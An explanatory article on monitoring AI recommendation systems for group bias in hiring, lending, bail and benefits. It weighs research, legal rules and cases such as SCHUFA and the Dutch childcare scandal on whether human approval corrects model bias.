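# Fairness monitoring of AI recommendations in consequential decisions, and whether human approval corrects bias

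## How a model's recommendation becomes a decision

Fairness monitoring of AI recommendations means measuring, over time, whether a model that advises on decisions about people favours some groups over others. Employers use such models to choose whom to interview, and lenders to choose whom to lend to. Courts consult them on whom to release before trial, and public agencies on which families or benefit claims to investigate. In most of these settings the model has no formal power to decide. It produces a recommendation (a score, a ranking or a suggested action), which a human reviewer, such as a judge, recruiter or caseworker, accepts or changes before it takes effect. This step is called human approval, or sign-off, and a final decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

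Lawmakers and companies often present human approval as a safeguard against biased models. Its ability to correct bias depends on where it comes in the process and which cases reach the reviewer. Hiring is a useful example because its steps are easy to tell apart.

### One application, from submission to outcome

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of pymetrics, a vendor (a company that supplies models) that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The employers were deployers, meaning organisations that use a model to decide about people. Applicants went from an employer's site to the pymetrics platform and played 12 or 16 short games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. The company stored each applicant's play as numerical features and reused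 them if the applicant sought another position through pymetrics within 330 days, so one session could count towards several jobs.

The model then compared her with other people. To build a model for a client, pymetrics used the game data of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of what to look for, and random profiles from its database as examples of everyone else. This step can introduce bias. If past hiring kept a group out of a role, few of its members will be among those employees, and a model built to find people who resemble current staff may score that group lower even if it never receives anyone's race or sex. Pymetrics knew of this risk and aimed to remove such differences from each model before using it.

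The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Somebody chooses this kind of cut-off, and when two groups' scores are spread differently, moving it changes the gap between their pass rates as well as the number of people who pass. Some clients saw only whether an applicant was recommended, so their recruiters could not tell a score of 0.51 from one of 0.95. Other clients saw a red, yellow and green display, and others saw five tiers.

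After that, the employer decided whom to interview and whom to hire. The last step in the chain is the later outcome, which is how the person did in the job. The employer learns this only for people it hired, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. As a result, an employer can discover that it made a bad hire but rarely finds out that someone it rejected would have done well.

People can also shape the result before the model runs. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, which searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. An employer submits a vacancy, which may already contain a gendered job title or require more experience than the work needs. A single analyst turns the vacancy into filters and search words, then picks a shortlist from the profiles the platform returns. The employer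 makes the final choice.

The agency keeps no record of the search words, the candidates the search left out, or the analyst's reasons for passing someone over, and it does not systematically collect data on what happened after the shortlist. The vendor does not disclose its matching and ranking method. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure differences in who reached the shortlist, but not how much the candidate pool, the platform and the analyst each contributed to them. This is a serious gap, because finding out whether human approval corrects a model requires separate records of what the model advised and what the person did.

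A deployer could keep such records at each point:

| Point in the process | What the deployer could record | What the record makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Every application, with its date and, where the law allows, the applicant's group | Comparing those who applied with those who advanced |
| Search or score | Search terms, inputs, score and model version | Re-running old cases and dating a change in the model |
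| Cut-off | The threshold in force and who set it | Testing whether another threshold would narrow a gap |
| Recommendation | What the reviewer saw on the screen | Knowing what information the reviewer had |
| Approval | The decision, the time spent and the reason for any override | Separating the reviewer's effect from the model's |
| Later outcome | Performance, repayment or a new arrest, for those whose outcome is visible | Checking whether the model errs more often for one group |

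Group membership is often the hardest entry to fill in. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decided whether the vendor could ask. In Barcelona, 24% of records do not list gender.

### Who reaches the reviewer

The positions that pymetrics screened drew an average of 2,404 applications each. At five minutes per application, one recruiter would need about 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them all. The model did not recommend 41.8% of applications, or roughly 1,000 for an average position. Bommasani and colleagues treat these applications as rejected because a hiring manager is unlikely to look at them further. They note an exception for jobs with fewer applicants, where earlier research found that recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

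In high-volume hiring, approval often covers only the favourable recommendations. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the model recommends 600 of the men and 450 of the women. A recruiter reads only the recommended files, applies the same standard to all of them and invites one in ten, which gives 60 men and 45 women. The women's success rate was three quarters of the men's before her review, and it is still three quarters afterwards. She cannot invite any qualified women among the 550 whom the model screened out, because she does not see their files.

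The recruiter could narrow the gap in one legitimate way, by judging candidates on merit. If the model in effect held women to a higher standard, the 450 women who passed may be stronger on average than the 600 men, and she would then invite more than one in ten of them. To invite as many women as men, she would have to invite 60 women, or about 13%, and she would still be choosing only from candidates the model had passed.

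Which recommendations a person reviews depends on the setting. A judge deciding on pretrial release normally sees every defendant, whatever the risk score. In fraud detection, the model flags people for investigation. The investigator may clear someone who was flagged wrongly, but nobody reviews the people who weren't flagged. In each setting, the first thing to establish about an approval step is which recommendations no person sees.

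### Approval, exceptions and aggregate supervision

"A human in the loop" can describe three different jobs. A reviewer may approve every case, as a judge does. A reviewer may see only exceptions, such as scores close to the cut-off or cases where the applicant complains. Or a supervisor may leave individual cases alone and monitor how many people the system recommends, from which groups, and how those numbers change from month to month.

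Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study results across many cases and then retrain the model or redesign the work around it. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. They treat monitoring fairness between groups as longer-term work on aggregate data, and the example above shows why. The model recommended 60% of men and 45% of women, but no single file contains those rates, so a recruiter could read every recommended application carefully without learning them.

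Each arrangement therefore has a weakness. Case-by-case approval can catch a misread qualification but is unlikely to reveal a pattern across applicants. Reviewing only exceptions saves time, but its value depends on how the deployer defines an exception. If only borderline scores go to a person, nobody reviews an applicant whom the model wrongly scores at 0.1. Aggregate supervision can reveal a pattern, but usually after the system has turned people away, so any remedy mostly helps later applicants. Deployers can combine the three, and Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs several layers. They also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A recruiter who approves a shortlist but can't see the rejected applicants is in roughly that position.

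### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because they belong to a protected group, which is a group defined by a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule or tool disadvantages one group more than another, whatever the intent. Both can occur on the Barcelona platform. Its search filters include sex and age, so an analyst who filtered out women would be committing disparate treatment. An analyst who searched for a phrase that is more common in men's profiles would cause disparate impact, possibly without knowing it.

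Disparate impact entered US employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court barred an employer from requiring a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, because both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees and neither was significantly related to job performance. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule.

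The rule compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's cases that receive the favourable recommendation or decision. Under the codified text in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The women in the example above would fall below that line, since their rate is three quarters of the highest group's rate. The agencies intended the rule as a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

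A disparity alone does not make an employer liable. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice caused it. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) reduces the question to whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

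Under the Guidelines, the agencies look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process for a job. If that result shows no adverse impact, they will usually not expect the employer to examine the parts of the process. A biased model would therefore normally escape scrutiny if a reviewer offset its bias, or if an unrelated later step happened to cancel it. Anyone who wants to know what the reviewer contributes still has to measure both the model's recommendations and the reviewer's decisions.

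The Guidelines' future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional, reasoning that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, has acted to remove references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths figure has also been used outside US enforcement. Galdón-Clavell applied it in Barcelona, although EU and Spanish law, which prohibit indirect discrimination on similar reasoning, set no numerical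 threshold.

### What the reviewer does with the advice

Even a reviewer who sees every case may simply agree with the model. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should lead to a different decision. A recruiter shows it if she rejects an applicant because the model's label is "do not recommend", even though the applicant's file describes ten years of success in the same job.

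Automation bias involves neglecting other evidence, so a high acceptance rate alone cannot establish it. A reviewer who accepts 95% of recommendations may be deferring to the model, or the model may be right 95% of the time. To detect automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong and the reviewer had the means to notice. The term hardly applies to a reviewer who receives only a score, because she has no other evidence to neglect, but her approval adds no protection against a wrong recommendation either.

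Reviewers can also reject sound advice. If they do this more often for one group than for another, their decisions will be unfair even if the recommendations were fair. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, so a high rate of overrides does not prove that approval is working.

### General-purpose language models

Pymetrics built its models for particular roles from data about people in those roles. Because the same input always gave the same score, Bommasani and colleagues could calculate what would have happened if applicants had applied to every position. A language model, by contrast, takes written instructions and a document, and returns text. The same general model can rank CVs or summarise loan files and benefit claims if given different instructions. It can also write out reasons for its recommendation, which gives the reviewer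 more to check but may also make the recommendation more persuasive.

A general model rented from a supplier is harder to monitor than older systems for two reasons. The deployer can alter its recommendations by rewording a prompt, which is a much smaller change than building a new model and easier to leave out of the records. The supplier can also update the model without visibly changing the product, so a fairness test from March may describe a system that is no longer in use in June. Older systems changed too. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching the shortlist shrank between 2017 and 2022 although nobody had documented any retraining, and Galdón-Clavell lists changes in the applicants, the analysts' habits, the labour market and the platform itself among the ways such systems shift. But when thousands of organisations rent a general model from one supplier,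 a single update can alter recommendations in all of them at once.

A deployer that puts a person at the end of this process relies on two assumptions that it could check. The first is that someone can detect unequal effects in time to act on them. The second is that the reviewer removes those effects, rather than leaving them unchanged or adding to them.

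## The case for requiring human approval

Supporters of human approval usually argue that it improves decisions because a reviewer will catch some of the model's mistakes, including biased ones. Some also believe that institutions owe people a human decision about a job, a loan or their liberty, even if a machine would decide just as well. Evidence about reviewers' accuracy can strengthen or weaken the first argument, but it cannot settle the second.

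### What a reviewer can add

A model can use only the inputs that its designers chose and somebody recorded. A caseworker may know more, such as that a claimant's income appears as zero because an employer sent its payroll file late. Economists call this private information. A reviewer who departs from the model's score only when such information improves the decision will decide at least as well as the model. But a reviewer who gives it too much weight can do worse than the model alone. The child welfare studies discussed later test whether workers use such knowledge well.

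Private information can also narrow a disparity. In the earlier example, a model recommended 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. Suppose the recruiter now reads the rejected files too, and finds that the model marked down 100 of the women and 20 of the men for employment gaps that were parental leave. If she corrects this mistake by restoring all 120, without considering anyone's sex, then 620 men and 550 women pass. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, rises from 0.75 to about 0.89, above the four-fifths line.

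A reviewer also understands what the numbers mean. If a typing error lists a job applicant as ten years old, a model may still return a score, but a person will see that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this way of reducing harm through oversight error detection. They rank it as more demanding than handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and less demanding than synergy, in which the person must override wrong outputs and trust sound ones well enough that the pair outperforms either alone. Error detection works only if the error is visible. A reviewer can easily spot an impossible age, but an applicant's score of 0.42 looks ordinary even if an unbiased model would have given her 0.55.

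The person affected is often the best source of missing facts. A judge can hear a defendant explain why he missed a court date, whereas a model may receive only the record that he missed it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must let welfare recipients argue their case in person before cutting off their benefits, partly because many recipients could not do so effectively in writing. The same difficulty arises when an automated system accepts only the answers that fit its form.

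### Someone to hold responsible

Unlike a model, a manager who fires someone can answer for the decision, because she can explain it and her employer can discipline her if she decided carelessly. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's new law on automated firing, said that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans", according to MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Responsibility may also improve decisions, if a reviewer who expects to give reasons reads the file more carefully.

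Organisations can be liable even if no individual approves a decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, and courts divide fault between the deployer and the developer. Requiring human approval adds a particular person who considered the case and can explain the result. Holding her responsible is fair only if she understands enough to recognise a problem and has enough power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues set the same two conditions for intervention.

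### A decision owed to the person

If researchers proved that a model made fairer and more accurate pretrial release decisions than any judge, someone who supports human approval only for its results should give it up, but someone who thinks defendants are owed a human decision could still defend it. On this view, a risk score treats a defendant as one instance of a statistical pattern, while a decision to jail him should respond to his own conduct and to what he says about it. The person who jails him should also be able to understand what losing his liberty means to him, and should owe him reasons.

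One objection is that judges generalise from past cases too, and often less consistently than a model. Another is that requiring a human decision can harm people, since a judge may keep a defendant in jail whom the fairer model would have released. Defenders can partly answer this second objection by treating the human decision as a right that people may waive if they prefer the model.

Even on this view, the quality of the review matters. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after four seconds has not listened to the person affected or formed any reasons, so that person has not received the decision she was owed, even if the outcome is correct. Evidence about whether reviewers really consider cases is therefore relevant to this view, while evidence about accuracy is not.

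### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law of 2016, comes closest to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

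Because of the word "solely", whether the article applies to a decision depends on how much human involvement there was. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture is not enough to take a decision outside the article. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission had already voiced the concern behind both positions in 1992, when it explained a draft of the GDPR's predecessor and warned that a computer's result can seem so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility.

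The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every recommendation, but Article 14 does require two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

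Most deployers do not have to comply yet. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk duties, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put the delay into law that July. The duties for hiring, credit and benefits systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to the regulation's preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. The regulation also relaxes a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.

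### State law in the United States

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which focused on discrimination by high-risk systems, never took effect. The state repealed it in May 2026 and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, a narrower law centred on transparency. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

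Colorado's new law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. If an automated tool materially influenced an adverse decision, the person affected can request "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". This is an appeal after the decision, so it does not protect people who do not ask for it. The law's definition of meaningful review addresses automation bias by excluding reviewers who default to the system's output. The law also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for certain kinds of human review, although a slanted summary could influence a reviewer as much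 as a score.

The state attorney general must write the detailed rules. The August draft would require the reviewer to be independent where feasible and bar the reviewer from using automated decision tools in the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The rules were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a year's delay after publication, a grace period or staged deadlines, with human review among the first duties to apply.

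California has taken two approaches. Its privacy rules on automated decisions, also due to start on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that such a business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. This requirement does not cover a tool used solely to assess how well a job applicant could perform, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, so whether an applicant can demand a human appeal depends on evidence about the tool.

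The other approach is SB 947, which requires human involvement before an employer disciplines or fires someone but does not cover hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

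The legislature weakened this duty before passing it. An earlier version, summarised in a California Legislature bill analysis, required an independent investigation whenever a system's output assisted the decision. The final law applies the duty only when the employer relies primarily on the system, and it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse system wrongly records a worker as idle, a manager who checks only the system's activity log will find the same error and may take it as confirmation.

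### Developers' usage policies

AI developers impose similar conditions on their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, housing, credit, insurance and essential government services. Google's policy of December 2024 barred automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in similar fields unless a human supervises them. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 was more specific, requiring a qualified professional to review output in consumer-facing uses such as insurance, lending and employment before it became final. These conditions apply even to customers in places with no comparable law. They are hard to enforce because a developer that supplies a general model may see the prompt and the answer but not what a recruiter does next.

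### What the rules assume, and what deployers must prove

The legal rules differ on when a person must step in, but they all depend on a reviewer who can change the result and does some work on the case.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Work on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | Considers all the relevant data |
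| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Has the necessary competence and training | Monitors the system and interprets its output |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Has training in the review | Considers relevant, available primary evidence |
| California privacy rules | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
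| California SB 947 | Can bar use of the output by finding it wrong | No stated requirement | Corroborates the decision with data or other evidence |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for this work. Pymetrics, the hiring vendor described earlier, turned away about 1,000 applications for an average position. If all those applicants requested a review under a law like Colorado's, a recruiter who spent five minutes on each would need about 83 hours. If one in ten asked, she would need about eight. Colorado's statute does not define "commercially reasonable", so it is unclear how much of this work an employer could refuse.

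When the rules require proof, it is mostly proof that review took place. In Colorado, deployers must keep compliance records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the review duty, usually after giving the deployer 60 days to correct a violation. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Act regulates the system's design and the overseer's qualifications. Neither sets a rate at which reviewers must catch wrong recommendations.

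Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. The employer does not have to show that its reviewers can recognise a wrong output. It could comply even if its reviewer had corroborated every output she received, as long as she checked each one against some supporting information.

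## The case against relying on human approval

Critics of human approval agree that reviewers do not reliably correct the models they oversee, but they disagree about the remedy. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, wants public agencies to justify a model and show that people can oversee it before using it. Several economists, by contrast, suggest from their data that organisations may do better if people override a sound model less often. Any bias would then have to be corrected in the model itself.

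### What oversight policies assume

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on a particular output, that is, human approval. Twenty of the texts restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

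Green argues first that people cannot do what these policies require. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In research he cites, people followed wrong advice and rejected accurate advice, and some US judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Under policies that require meaningful review, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the model, understand it and weigh the other evidence. Most judges and caseworkers can already disagree with it. In some experiments, explanations of a model's output led people to trust it even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

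Green also gives a reason to expect human review to fail. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. This argument is weaker when reviewers have information the algorithm lacks, because they can then correct a wrong input without being better predictors overall. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His evidence better supports the claim that reviewers often fail than the claim that they must.

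Green then argues that if approval does not protect people but officials believe it does, they will adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some. Since the court relied on the score having made no difference, it is hard to defend the ruling by saying that a score may properly tip a close case without determining it.

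Green adds that even excellent reviewers would not make every tool acceptable. People who object to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance would object even more if it worked well. This argument rests on a judgement about rights, so better evidence about reviewers would not refute it.

### Who takes the blame

Approval can also move responsibility from the people who chose a system to the person who signs off its output. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this effect after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over the system.

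One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so operators inferred the level from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off emergency pumps that should have stayed on. Early press coverage blamed human error, although the plant's designers had left out the direct indicator and its managers had neglected maintenance. The blame went elsewhere in another of her cases, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the story reached the public. Elish writes about how people perceive blame and leaves open how courts assign liability.

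Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and disciplined the officers, while admitting that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but no officer reviewing a single match could undo the department leaders' decision to use a tool with that error rate, almost entirely on Black suspects.

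### Institutional oversight

Under Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency first writes a public justification for using the algorithm. Then either a democratically accountable body, such as a city council, or the public, through a formal comment process, must approve the justification before the agency can use the algorithm.

The justification has to show that the use is not one that should be banned outright, and then answer two questions: how much individual judgement the decision needs, and how far independent tests show the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection. Together the answers suggest who should decide:

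| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also test them together. Green suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the practitioners who will use the tool. After launch, the agency would keep tracking overrides, including whether they differ by race. Its reviewers would be presumed ineffective until the agency proves otherwise. None of the policies Green surveyed required this joint testing before deployment.

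The proposal requires an agency to justify an algorithm with evidence before using it. The drawback is that officials keep deciding without the tool in the meantime, and they may be more biased than it is. Green says that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, but a flawed model still has to be compared with flawed officials, and the economists start from that comparison.

### Limiting discretion and correcting the model

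The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. They call this inconsistency noise. If a judge's departures from a model's recommendations mostly reflect noise or prejudice, giving her more freedom to override them will make decisions worse.

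*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared New York City judges with a model trained to predict whether a defendant would miss court. The study used more than 750,000 bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which is known as the problem of selective labels. However, judges received cases more or less at random, and some released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, simulate jailing those the model rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of stricter judges, and compare the results.

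In simulations of bail decisions, following the model cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 42% without more missed dates. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government summary, reports that judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated most likely to flee. It adds that the model did not use race or ethnicity and that relying on its predictions could reduce racial disparities. A second model, trained to imitate the judges' own decisions, outperformed the judges, which suggests that their departures from their usual pattern more often reflected noise than insight.

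These judges never saw the model's scores, so the study shows what could happen if the model decided, not how judges would use its advice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied managers who did receive advice. Their data came from 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call centre jobs, where the median worker left after 99 days. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could hire whomever they preferred.

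Because the firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about a quarter longer. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions open to them, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, but some made far more than others. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with about 6% shorter job tenures. At sites with an exception rate that far above average, the gain from introducing the test fell from roughly 26% to 9%. If managers had made more exceptions because they knew something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

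A manager might also make exceptions because the green applicants that month were unusually weak. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but hired later. Greens passed over in favour of a red applicant went on to stay in the job about 14% longer than the red applicant. Greens passed over in favour of a yellow applicant stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. In a smaller sample, exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive workers either.

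This is good but not conclusive evidence that managers in these firms overruled the test too often. The researchers could not see job offers, so some exceptions may have followed a refusal by a green applicant. The findings are not evidence about discrimination, because Hoffman and colleagues did not compare exceptions by race or sex. They use "bias" for any preference or mistake that works against the firm's interest, so a manager who hired her friends' children would count as biased whatever the effect on any protected group.

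The argument for fixing the model therefore also depends on a model's bias being easier to correct than that of many separate reviewers. Suppose the employer in the earlier hiring example corrected its model so that it recommended 600 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women. If its recruiters then rejected 5% of the recommended men and 15% of the recommended women for reasons unrelated to the job, 570 men and 510 women would remain, and the impact ratio would fall from 1 to 0.89. The employer could restore equality by retraining dozens of recruiters, but restricting their overrides is usually quicker.

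### Approval as a way around the law

A law limited to solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer even if she changes nothing. Dividing the work between companies can have the same effect. A vendor calculates a score and says its client makes the decision, and the client has a person approve the result.

In a case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted this, she could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA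 would have had no duty to disclose the information and the lender, which did have that duty, would not have had the information.

The court avoided this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". When a score plays such a determining role, Article 22 applies to the agency that produces it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor if employers almost never interviewed the people it scored poorly.

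Under the ruling, how a reviewer behaves matters more than whether one is present, but how widely the ruling applies depends on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The judges did not say how often a client must follow a score before it counts as determining. The case also involved a separate agency and lender, so it does not directly settle what happens when a bank scores applicants itself and its own employee signs off. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal, and whether an exception made the scoring lawful.

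### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority began using a risk model in 2013 to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the model had treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk and judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that a civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no information about why they had scored highly. Many parents who had made small mistakes had to repay all the benefits they had received, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

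The case shows that a discriminatory input can stay in use for years while people review the files it selects. Even a perfect reviewer might not have removed its effect. Suppose that 10% of applicants in each group make a mistake, and that the model flags 20% of non-Dutch applicants and 10% of Dutch applicants. Suppose also that, within each group, the model is no better than chance at finding mistakes. A reviewer who judged every flagged file correctly would find mistakes by 2% of all non-Dutch applicants and 1% of Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants would be twice as likely to face repayment, although both groups made mistakes equally often.

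The investigations did not measure whether reviewers cleared non-Dutch applicants more or less often than Dutch ones, so they do not show whether the reviewers narrowed or widened the gap. The model also did not cause all of the harm. The authority also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers, and the rule that small mistakes could cost a family its entire benefit would have been harsh even with a perfectly fair model.

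### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna did these reviews. A system called PXDX compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. According to former employees, the system sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

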